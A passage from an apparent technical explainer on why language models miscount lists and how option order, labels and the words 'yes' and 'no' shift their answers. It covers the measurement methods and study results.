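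When models miscount by a wide margin, they tend to give the same round numbers whatever the length of the list, which looks more like guessing than counting. Together with the effect of separators, this is strong evidence that they don't use a general counting procedure. They seem to track quantity with methods that work over a limited range, and parts of the count can still be correct when the total is wrong.

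### Why common numbers are easier to produce

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, had already explained why a model might favour round numbers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer depends on how well it fits the list and on how common it is in text:

P(answer | list) ∝ P(list | answer) × P(answer)

If only one number fits the evidence, its frequency in text makes no difference. But when a model is unsure of a list's length, more common numbers have an advantage. Suppose a list has 29 items, and the model's evidence gives 29 a likelihood of 0.5 and 30 a likelihood of 0.3. If 30 is three times as common in text as 29, multiplying likelihood by relative frequency gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for 29 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for 30. The model then gives 30 a probability of 0.9/1.4, or 64%. In log-odds, the higher frequency of 30 adds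 ln 3 = 1.10 in its favor, which is enough to reverse the answer here.

McCoy and colleagues asked five models to count the words in lists, and accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number was and 0.70 with the number's size, ignoring the sign of the correlation. For Claude 3, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3.

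Smaller numbers also tend to be more common, so these correlations can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of frequency. The preprint *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a better test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared numbers that were at least twice as common as a neighbour one or two away with those neighbours, keeping the average size of the two groups the same. Both models were much more accurate when the correct answer was the common number.

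### Cities, chemicals and phone numbers

In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka also found that more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten. They mainly tested whether accuracy depends on what the model counts, using lists of cities, chemicals, addresses, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. Each list had 7 to 650 items, with no duplicates, separated by vertical bars.

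The difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest kinds of list was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The study's headline figure of over 40% therefore comes from o3 alone. With 80 lists of each kind, even if all six kinds were equally difficult, chance would produce an average gap of up to about 14 points between the best and worst. Chance could therefore explain the gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi, but the gaps for o3 and Claude are too large.

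Telling o3 and Claude what the separator was, or putting tags around every item, barely changed their gaps. When the researchers made lists with equal numbers of tokens, the gaps exceeded 25 points in all four models. This control is weak because chemical names averaged 41 tokens and city names about three, so a list of 1,000 tokens could hold more than 200 cities but only about 24 chemicals.

It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes the differences in accuracy. Shuffling the tokens inside each item changed accuracy, which Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to meaning. However, shuffling made little difference when the prompt also named the separator. The models may be reacting to the typical form of a chemical name or phone number rather than to its meaning.

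The differences can matter in practice even when models have a Python tool. The three models the researchers tested with one became more accurate overall, but the gaps between kinds of item grew.

### Typical wrong answers

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models made many mistakes even at these lengths, and the mistakes differed between model families. Four of the models show the range:

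| Model | Correct, common words (%) | Correct, random strings (%) | Most frequent wrong answers | Wrong answers that were too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 92 | 12, 14, 8 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38 | 46 | 10, 11, 12 | 94 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30 | 45 | 11, 8, 9 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43 | 54 | 11, 10, 12 | 99 |

These figures are for lists of common words, except for the accuracy on random strings. All seven models did better on random strings, even though the longest such lists had about four times as many tokens per item. Having more tokens per item therefore can't explain the errors.

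When the correct count was odd, Qwen2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number instead. It counted every list of 10 common words correctly, but only 5% of those with 11. For one list of 11 items, after the first digit "1", it gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" only 0.111. A program reading these token probabilities would have recorded 12 as a confident answer.

These patterns can differ between models in the same family. Gemma-2-27B also tended to turn odd numbers into even ones, but Gemma-2-9B gave the same middling number for longer lists. How often a number appears in text doesn't fully explain accuracy either. Overall, accuracy tended to be higher for numbers that appeared more often in a sample of 50,000 of OLMo's training documents (a correlation of 0.66), but not for lists of eight or more items (−0.12).

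### What a linear probe can show

Ait Hou and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the correct length was still present inside the models. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated length = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b using lists of known length, then rounded the estimates for other lists. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still gave the correct length in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled lengths were right only about 7% of the time.

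This shows that a simple formula can estimate a list's true length from the models' activity, but not that the models have a general counter. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items estimated about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items and got none right. It did much better when only one length was missing from its training, with over 70% correct for each missing length from 11 to 14.

As with letter counts, the probe may be detecting information that the model doesn't use. To check, Dai and Fan shifted the activity in six open models in the direction that the probe associated with a different count. Shifting it at the end of the prompt almost never changed the answer, but shifting it at every item, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answer in three of the models.

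Datta and colleagues suggested that late layers suppress correct letter counts, and something similar may happen with lists. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late component. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, so similar mistakes can have different causes. In a broader test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

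Another possible cause of miscounting is attention concentrated on only a few of the repeated items, but *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) rules this out for five small Llama and Qwen models. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, and these models spread it about as widely over the list when they miscounted as when they counted correctly.

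### Written working and short lists

When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three models to write out the items before giving the total, the errors they had found almost disappeared, and accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. In Dai and Fan's test, by contrast, turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity across 77 pairs of measurements, though it multiplied token use by a median factor of 224.

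Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can keep track of "apple" and "banana" by name, but can't tell which of 200 identical a's it has reached. In many of the failures, the model wrote out its own copy of the list and counted that, often stopping at a round number. Their explanation can't be complete, because more reasoning didn't noticeably improve o3's accuracy on lists of different cities or chemicals. Those lists were also much longer than the 15-item lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used.

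Some newer models count short lists accurately, even without reasoning. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models three worked examples and then asked for the length of a list. The model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the one with 4 billion 96%, and the one with 9 billion 100%. Apart from the smallest model, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% on lists of up to 20 items. Dai and Fan measured a capacity of 35 for the 9-billion model with reasoning off, which is consistent with these results. But the same model was right only 16% of the time when asked for an item by its position from the end of a 20-item list.

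## Why the order of the options changes the probabilities

In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what year the BBC started broadcasting radio. With the options 1917, 1922, 1925 and 1927, labelled A to D, the model correctly answered B. When they rearranged the years to 1917, 1927, 1922 and 1925, the model answered B again, which now meant 1927.

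This is an order effect, a change in an answer or its probability caused only by reordering the options. The example doesn't reveal whether the model favoured the letter B or the second place in the list, because B stood in second place both times. A class probability can combine four things:

- a position preference, which is a leaning towards whatever stands in a given place
- a label preference, which is a leaning towards a symbol such as "B", whatever it stands for
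- a word preference, which is a leaning towards an answer word such as "yes" or "positive", whatever the question
- the model's real leaning, which is what it would favour if the form of the question had no effect

### Adding preferences in log-odds

Suppose a classifier reads a customer's message and chooses between "refund" and "no refund". Call its real leaning towards "refund" s, measured in log-odds, and its preference for whichever option comes first b. In the simplest model, the log-odds of "refund" are s + b when it comes first and s − b when it comes second. With b = 2, the probabilities are:

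| Real leaning s | "Refund" first | "Refund" second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98% |

When s = 0, the message favors neither answer, so the order determines which one the model chooses. When s = 3, the model chooses "refund" in both orders, so a tester who compares only the answers would find no order effect. But a program that forwards messages at a threshold of 90% would forward this one in only one order. A tester who can read both log-odds, here 5 and 1, can recover s as their average (3) and b as half their difference (2).

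Testers usually reorder the contents and leave the labels where they are, so A always comes first. If the model also has a preference c for the letter A, the test measures only the sum b + c. *PageRecall* (2026) describes this problem in a system that chose D too often, where D was always the last option. The two preferences can also cancel. With b = 2 and c = −2, swapping the contents changes nothing, but removing the letters reveals an order effect.

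For longer lists, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, multiply the model's prior preference for each label by its belief in the content beside it:

P(label i) ∝ preference(i) × belief(content beside label i)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the two-option model. The preference here covers both the label and its position, since each label normally appears in the same position.

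The formula assumes that reordering the options changes neither the model's belief in each one nor its preferences. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a model may judge "1925" differently if it has just read "1922". The preference can also vary between questions. If b is 2 for one question and 1 for another, subtracting 2 from both overcorrects the second.

Jiao and colleagues state a theorem that dividing out an estimated prior can't make an order-dependent model independent of order. The theorem fails for a model that follows the additive rule exactly, because removing the correct b leaves s in both orders. It is better read as a warning about models that depart from the rule, as real ones do.

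### Swapping labels and places separately

In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to classify 10,000 snippets of film reviews, half positive and half negative. The options were "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and they compared the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B". The model classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

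That result fits a preference for the word "positive", for the last option or for the letter B. To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the words and the order of the lines separately. The table gives the answer that each preference would favour and the one that Llama 2 actually favoured:

| Options, in order | Word "positive" | Last place | Letter B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
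| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |

Only a preference for B fits all four rows. The researchers could reasonably have concluded from the first two rows alone that the model favours the most recent option.

They then relabelled the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The model now classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones correctly, which raised its overall accuracy from about 58% to 86%. Llama 2 could therefore judge the reviews much better than its first answers suggested. The remaining gap may reflect difficulty with positive reviews, but it could also come from a new preference for the label N or for the option listed last.

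*ABCD* (2026) isolates these preferences another way, using nonsense questions that give a model no reason to choose any option. In the additive model, the real leaning s is then 0 and only the preferences remain.

### Are labels or positions more important?

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and concluded that label preference was the main cause of order effects. They first measured how accuracy on MMLU, a large exam with four options per question, changed with the position of the correct answer. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

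To find the cause, the team calculated the recall of each label. The recall of A is the share of questions with A as the correct answer that the model gets right. A model with no preference should have about the same recall for every label, so the team used the standard deviation of the recalls to measure the imbalance. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU:

| Labels | Standard deviation of recalls | Accuracy (%) |
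|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8 |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 |

When the labels were shuffled, B could appear in any position, so a preference for certain positions would no longer favour any one letter. The imbalance hardly changed, which suggests that it comes from the letters themselves. When the labels were removed, only a position preference could remain, and most of the imbalance disappeared.

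This didn't hold for every model. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B remained clearly unbalanced without labels. In two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three exams. This would happen if the models' preferences for certain labels and certain positions had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the labels also changed how the researchers measured the models' choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of entire options, adjusted for length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in measurement.

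Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about commercial models. They gave six models each question twice and counted how often the answer changed (the flip rate). In one test, they reversed the labels and left the contents in place. In another, they reversed the order of the lines, so each label stayed with its content. In a third, they reversed the contents and left the labels in place, as in ordinary reordering.

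The table gives the percentage of changed answers on MMLU and on Winogrande, a test of common sense with two options per question:

| What the researchers reversed | Gemini Pro, MMLU | GPT-3.5, MMLU | Llama-2-7B, Winogrande | Llama-2-13B, Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 88.7 |
| Labels and contents together | 32.1 | 31.0 | 96.6 | 3.8 |
| Contents only | 36.3 | 28.8 | 100 | 99.6 |

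Llama-2-7B almost always chose the same position, whatever its label, while Llama-2-13B almost always chose the same label, wherever it appeared. Neither did better than guessing on this test. In the ordinary test, which reverses only the contents of the options, the two models look the same because both changed their answers almost every time.

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. The larger Llama 2 models were more sensitive to labels in 9 of 12, though mostly by small margins.

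The disagreement over GPT-3.5 may come partly from the different measures. If a new order changes the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the changes favour each position equally often, the flip rate is 30% but the recalls stay balanced. A position effect that favours the first option in some questions and the last in others would therefore be large in Wei and colleagues' results and small in those of Zheng and colleagues. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-3.5. The studies show that either preference can dominate, depending on the model and the task, so a tester can't assume one of them.

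### Close decisions between the leading options

The additive model predicts that order matters most when the real leaning is weak. Similarly, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that order changes an answer when a language model is unsure between its two or three leading options and also favours certain places. They allow the favoured places to vary between questions, which the simple model with a fixed b does not.

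The study tested GPT-4, InstructGPT and Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions. Its main measure, the sensitivity gap, is the difference between a model's accuracy when each question's options are in the best possible order and its accuracy when they are in the worst. Someone who knows the correct answers chooses both orders, so the gap measures what an adversary could achieve, which is far more than the typical effect of a random reordering. For example, a model that always answers A to four-option questions scores about 25% when the options are in random order. It scores 100% if the correct answer is always placed at A and 0% if it never is, so its sensitivity gap is 100 points.

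The abstract of the study's 2023 preprint puts the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders of the options at 13 to 75 percentage points, and the published version puts it at 13 to 85. The published results support the higher figure, since Llama-2-13B scored 0% on abstract algebra in the worst order and 85% in the best, compared with 32% in the original order. The smallest gap was 13.1 points, for GPT-4 on logic puzzles, where its accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%. Without Llama, the largest gap would be 74.1 points, so the older range may date from before the researchers added that model.

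The evidence that uncertainty is responsible is mostly indirect. Models that made more errors had larger gaps, and order also affected InstructGPT on over 60% of the questions where it affected GPT-4. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer to these questions, the models answered "yes" over 94% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions that order didn't affect, especially since models can be biased towards the word "yes".

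A more direct test kept only the two options that the model ranked highest. GPT-4's accuracy on common-sense questions barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.2%, which suggests that the weaker options had little influence. Order usually mattered most when the two leading options were first and last in the list, and less when they were next to each other. This pattern failed in some cases, such as InstructGPT on law questions, where the arrangement meant to reduce the effect produced a larger share of the gap than the one meant to increase it.

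Wei and colleagues found that answers changed more often in harder subjects. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, a 10-point drop in Gemini Pro's accuracy went with a rise of about 10 points in its flip rate when only the option contents were reversed. The two smaller Llama 2 models, which found most subjects difficult, showed no clear pattern.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. A model that is 95% accurate in both orders can change its answer on at most 10% of the questions, because every change means it was wrong in at least one order. Stronger evidence requires a measure of the model's leaning that doesn't come from the same multiple-choice answers.

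### Word, position and verdict in yes/no questions

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, obtained such a measure for ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Different reasoning settings brought the total to 23 configurations, tested with 1.35 million separate calls. The questions concerned 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

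To estimate each model's real leaning, Huang asked it to rate both courses of action on numerical scales, with 24 combinations of scale and wording. The yes/no questions then asked "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the action that breaks the rule. A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. The yes-no bias is

d = P(yes to "approve") − P(no to "oppose")

It is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always answers "no" and +1 for one that always answers "yes".

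Huang also varied whether the prompt asked for "yes or no" or "no or yes". A preference for a word has the same effect in both versions, whereas a preference for a place reverses its effect. The average of the two biases therefore gives the word component, and half their difference gives the position component:

word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

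Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 with "yes" first. It favoured the word "no" and whichever word came last. The word component was −0.70 and the position component was −0.21, so its bias would be −0.49 with "no" first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar pattern, with a total bias of −0.74, of which −0.40 came from the word and −0.33 from the position.

Swapping "yes" and "no" can't show whether a model prefers a word or the verdict it expresses, because agreeing always means saying "yes". A bias towards agreeing and a bias against the word "yes" could also cancel out. Huang therefore had the models answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and made eight versions of each question by varying the meaning of the letters, the order of the choices and the verb (approve or oppose). Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer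 "verdict attachment".

For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, verdict attachment was close to zero, so their large biases came almost entirely from word and position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a yes-no bias of only −0.08 and a word component of −0.03, but a verdict attachment of +0.42. Its attachment stayed between +0.16 and +0.42 with other pairs of labels and at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 also had an attachment of about +0.3. A tester who only swapped the words would have ranked Luna among the least biased models.

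The size of Luna's attachment depends on the wording, however. Huang repeated the test with complete questions about the two opposite actions instead of changing only the verb. Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a preference for "no" appeared. The high figure may reflect how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose" more than a general tendency to agree.

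Huang's ratings also provide a better test of the additive model. The fitted formula gives the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / w))

where θ is the leaning measured by the ratings, m is the shift caused by a word or position, and w determines how sharply the answer changes near a tie. This is the same model as before, with s = θ/w and b = m/w. The observed pattern matched it. The two versions of a question gave similar answers when the model had a strong leaning and very different ones when it was nearly undecided.

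The formula also explains how a model can have a preference that barely shows in its overall bias. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no overall bias, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close decisions for it. The fit implies a preference for "no" of 1.2 in log-odds, which would reduce the probability of "yes" on an evenly balanced question from 50% to 23%.

Huang then used the additive model fitted to Haiku to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas. The average predictions were close to the observed values, at −0.44 against −0.49 for the word component and −0.37 against −0.32 for the position component. However, reusing the position component from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than using the additive model. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position.

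Asking the models to reason changed these preferences but did not remove them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the position component but left the word component. GPT-5.4 mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's bias barely changed, although its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. The models also often gave no reasoning when asked for it. At low effort, Sonnet 5 gave none in 99% of calls.

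All 23 configurations had at least one preference that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did under a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons and ignored very small effects. But the sizes of these preferences don't carry over directly to ordinary classification. Many of the dilemmas were close decisions, where preferences have the most influence. They have little influence when a model classifies a message that plainly asks for a refund.

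The models did have fairly stable underlying leanings. When they described their decision in their own words and other models classified those descriptions, the results agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

Other tests confirm that the preferred word depends on the model and the questions. *RBCorr* (2026) found that all the models it tested moderately preferred "no" on yes/no datasets, and that larger and instruction-tuned models answered more evenly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly preferred "yes" and others strongly preferred "no", including current reasoning models.

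### One-directional attention

Most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model's representation of the second option can therefore depend on the first, but not the other way round. The final token can draw on both options, but it can't change how the model represented them.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, provide the clearest evidence that this can cause an order effect. They tested 21 models on reading-comprehension questions, with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was little better than with no passage at all. The gap was 2.3 points in models that process the prompt in both directions before generating an answer, and almost zero in models such as BERT that use two-way attention throughout.

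These models differ in other ways too, so Ok and Lee also changed the attention directly. With the passage first, they blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is lower than with the passage last, so the change probably also did some general damage. With the passage last, they replaced the internal activity at the options with activity from the passage-first order, which raised accuracy by 6 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8 points.

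Moving the passage to the end lowered the score by 22 points when the correct answer was A, but by only 10 when it was D, the option next to the passage. This shows that an option's position can matter because of causal attention. The experiment didn't reorder the options, though, so it doesn't prove that causal attention explains the order effects in this section.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) offers a theory of why causal attention favours early tokens. In a text of three tokens, suppose each token draws equally on itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token gives a weight of 1/3 to each. In the next layer, it draws on tokens that have already absorbed the first one, so the first token's total weight is

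1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

The second token has a weight of 0.28 and the third 0.11. More layers increase the first token's advantage. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that favours nearby ones, which helps the last option. The balance between these two effects could explain why some models favour the first option and others the last, though the weights here assume that attention is spread evenly, which isn't true of real models.

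Removing the position encoding wouldn't stop a model from being sensitive to order. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models trained without it still learn where tokens are. They suggest that a model can estimate a token's position from how many other tokens that token can attend to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, therefore changed both the attention and the position encoding. They used two-way attention between documents and ordered the documents by the model's attention instead of their original order. This improved results on several tasks, which is further evidence that both components contribute to the effect of order.

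### Choosing an option and producing its label

Causal attention doesn't explain why Llama 2 favoured the label B wherever it appeared in the list. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that two instruction-tuned models first evaluate the options, then select one and finally connect it to a symbol. A preference for a letter could enter at that last step, after the model has selected the right option, but the study didn't test this.

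Evidence from GPT-2, a much older model, fits the idea. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced a preference for "A" to components near the final layers, including attention heads, which weigh different parts of the preceding text. In one example, a head gave more weight to the letter A than to the correct answer, B. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites later work that also linked particular heads to label preferences.

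Attention may also contribute to word preferences. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that models that tend to answer "no" give more attention to that word in the instructions. Adding "I don't know" as an option reduced this extra attention in Llama and Qwen but increased it in Mistral, which was also the only one of the three whose preference for negative answers rose. This is a correlation, so the attention could be a sign of the preference rather than its cause.

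*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how misleading such correlations can be. The study examined a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. In one model, the heads' bias scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on response length, which suggested that length explained the bias scores. But when Alam asked for very short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Switching off the selected heads did not reduce the biased answers. Explanations that attribute label preference to a few heads need the same kind of test.

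### Uneven answer keys in training data

Models could also learn to favor one letter from exams in which that letter is correct more often than the others. In a comment on Papadatos and Freedman's article, a former tutor recalled advising students to guess B, which was the correct answer to 38% of the questions on one school test.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence that training data alone doesn't determine which option labels a model favours. Models of different sizes in the same family learned from the same data but favoured different labels. Each model tended to favour similar labels across subjects, however, so the preference seems to be a fairly stable property of the individual model.

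Models that don't generate a label can also learn to prefer certain positions if correct answers appear there more often during training. *Maya a1* (2026) studies one such model, which computes a score for each option from its internal activity. The study's questions put the correct answer in each position equally often, so the order effects it measures can't come from an uneven answer key in those questions.

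## How large order effects are and how they are measured

A tester who wants to measure order effects has to decide which orders to compare. Four options can stand in 24 different orders, and asking every question 24 times is expensive. Rotation needs only four runs. Each time, every option moves down one place and the last one goes to the top:

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical |
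| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat |

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. They asked four times, with each option appearing once in each position. The model answered A every time. In the first run A was heat, so a test that used only that order would have recorded a correct answer. In the other three runs the model chose electrical, solar and light energy in turn. These decisions were fairly close: heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

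### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues measure order effects with two numbers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content in at least one rotation, so the radiator question counts as a flip even though the model's letter never changed. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that fall in each position, counting only the questions that flipped. A tester can calculate both without knowing the correct answers.

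Many studies report a single bias score instead. One such score pools the answers to all questions, finds the share that falls on each place and takes the standard deviation of those shares. With rotated options, this score is exactly the product of the other two numbers:

pooled score = flip rate × positional skew

To see why, take a question on which the model always chooses "heat". Since "heat" stands once in each place, the four answers are A, B, C and D, one of each. Questions with stable answers therefore always spread evenly, and only the changing ones can make the pooled shares uneven. If F is the flip rate and g(r) is the share of the changing questions' answers at place r, the pooled share at that place is

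f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/4 = F × (g(r) − 1/4)

Each deviation from an even split is F times the corresponding deviation among the changing questions, so the standard deviation is also F times as large.

Two invented models show what the single score hides:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 16% |
| Changing questions: answers at A, B, C, D | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
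| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| All questions: answers at A, B, C, D | 37%, 21%, 21%, 21% | 37%, 21%, 21%, 21% |
| Pooled score | 0.069 | 0.069 |

For model X, the skew is √((0.30² + 3 × 0.10²) / 4) = 0.173, and multiplying it by the flip rate gives 0.40 × 0.173 = 0.069. For model Y, the skew is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433, and the product is 0.16 × 0.433 = 0.069. The pooled shares are identical, so no statistic based on them can distinguish the models, even though model X gives order-dependent answers to two and a half times as many questions. Among real models, Qwen2.5-72B on a test of everyday physical reasoning and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same pooled score, although one had a high flip rate and low skew and the other had the reverse.

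The identity holds only if every option appears equally often in every position. If a tester used only the original order and its reverse, a model that always chose the option originally listed first would answer A in one order and D in the other, which would look like a preference for the ends of the list. Rotation avoids this, but it covers only four of the 24 possible orders. An answer that stays the same in all four could change in one of the other 20, so the flip rate over all 24 orders is at least as high as the rate over four.

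When the correct answers are known, a tester can also calculate the placement range. This is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when the correct option is at A in every question, then at B, and so on. The four rotations provide the data for this, since each question has its correct option at a given place in exactly one rotation. The model answers stable questions correctly in every rotation or in none, so they add nothing to the range. The placement range therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the range of accuracy among the changing questions.

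Model Y answers the changing questions correctly only when the correct option is at A, so its placement range is 16 points. Model X's range would also be about 16 points (0.40 × (0.55 − 0.15)) if the correct answers were unrelated to the model's preferences. The placement range therefore can't distinguish these two models either.

### Accuracy, close decisions and flips

Ok and colleagues measured these effects in 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 tests, although they did not run every model on every test. On tests with at least three options, the average placement range was 16.7 points. Order also affected rankings. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models on the same test, the model that was more accurate in one rotation was less accurate in another.

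More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33. Some of the first correlation is again arithmetic, because with four rotations the flip rate can't exceed 4 × (1 − accuracy). But the correlation was still −0.88 among models with accuracy of 75% or below, where this limit is at least 100% and so has no effect. It was −0.94 when the researchers measured accuracy on one set of questions and the flip rate on another.

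Flips were more common on close decisions, as the additive model of preferences predicts. The researchers measured how close each decision was by the gap between the two highest option probabilities in the original order. In the median test, a question whose answer flipped had a smaller gap than a stable one about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't merely reflect whether the answer is right. A tester who can see token probabilities can therefore roughly estimate from a single run which answers depend on order.

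A model with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate, because it can choose the same wrong answer every time. An older scoring method measures consistency and accuracy together by counting a question only if the model answers it correctly in two different orders. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B from 80.3% to 75.3% and that of the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B from 51.7% to 38.0%.

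The title of their study is misleading, because a model can't be right in both orders more often than it is right in either one. A score that requires both answers to be right would fall for any model whose answers vary, even if its accuracy were the same in each order. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, because more than 95% of the original questions listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling removes this help, and rotation disrupts it.

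### Order effects and random variation

The open-weight results come from token probabilities, so asking the same question in the same order should give the same answer. Testers can't assume this for commercial models that sample their answers. Ok and colleagues therefore put one of the four orders to three OpenAI models a second time, using 535 exam questions and asking for a single letter:

| Model | Flip rate over four orders (%) | Answers that differ between two orders (%) | Answers that differ when the same order is repeated (%) | Positional skew |
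|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 0.026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 0.011 |

The fair comparison is between the third and fourth columns, since both compare two calls. For Sol and Terra, changing the order made no more difference than asking again. Only Luna's answers changed detectably more often in a new order, by about four percentage points, so most of its 34.2% flip rate looks like random variation.

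Luna also shows the weakness of a pooled score. A third of its answers changed at least once, but the changing answers fell almost evenly on the four places, so its score was only 0.004. For a business that asks each question once, this instability matters whether it comes from the order or from chance. A correction for order would reduce only the part due to order.

### Moving the correct answer in an exam

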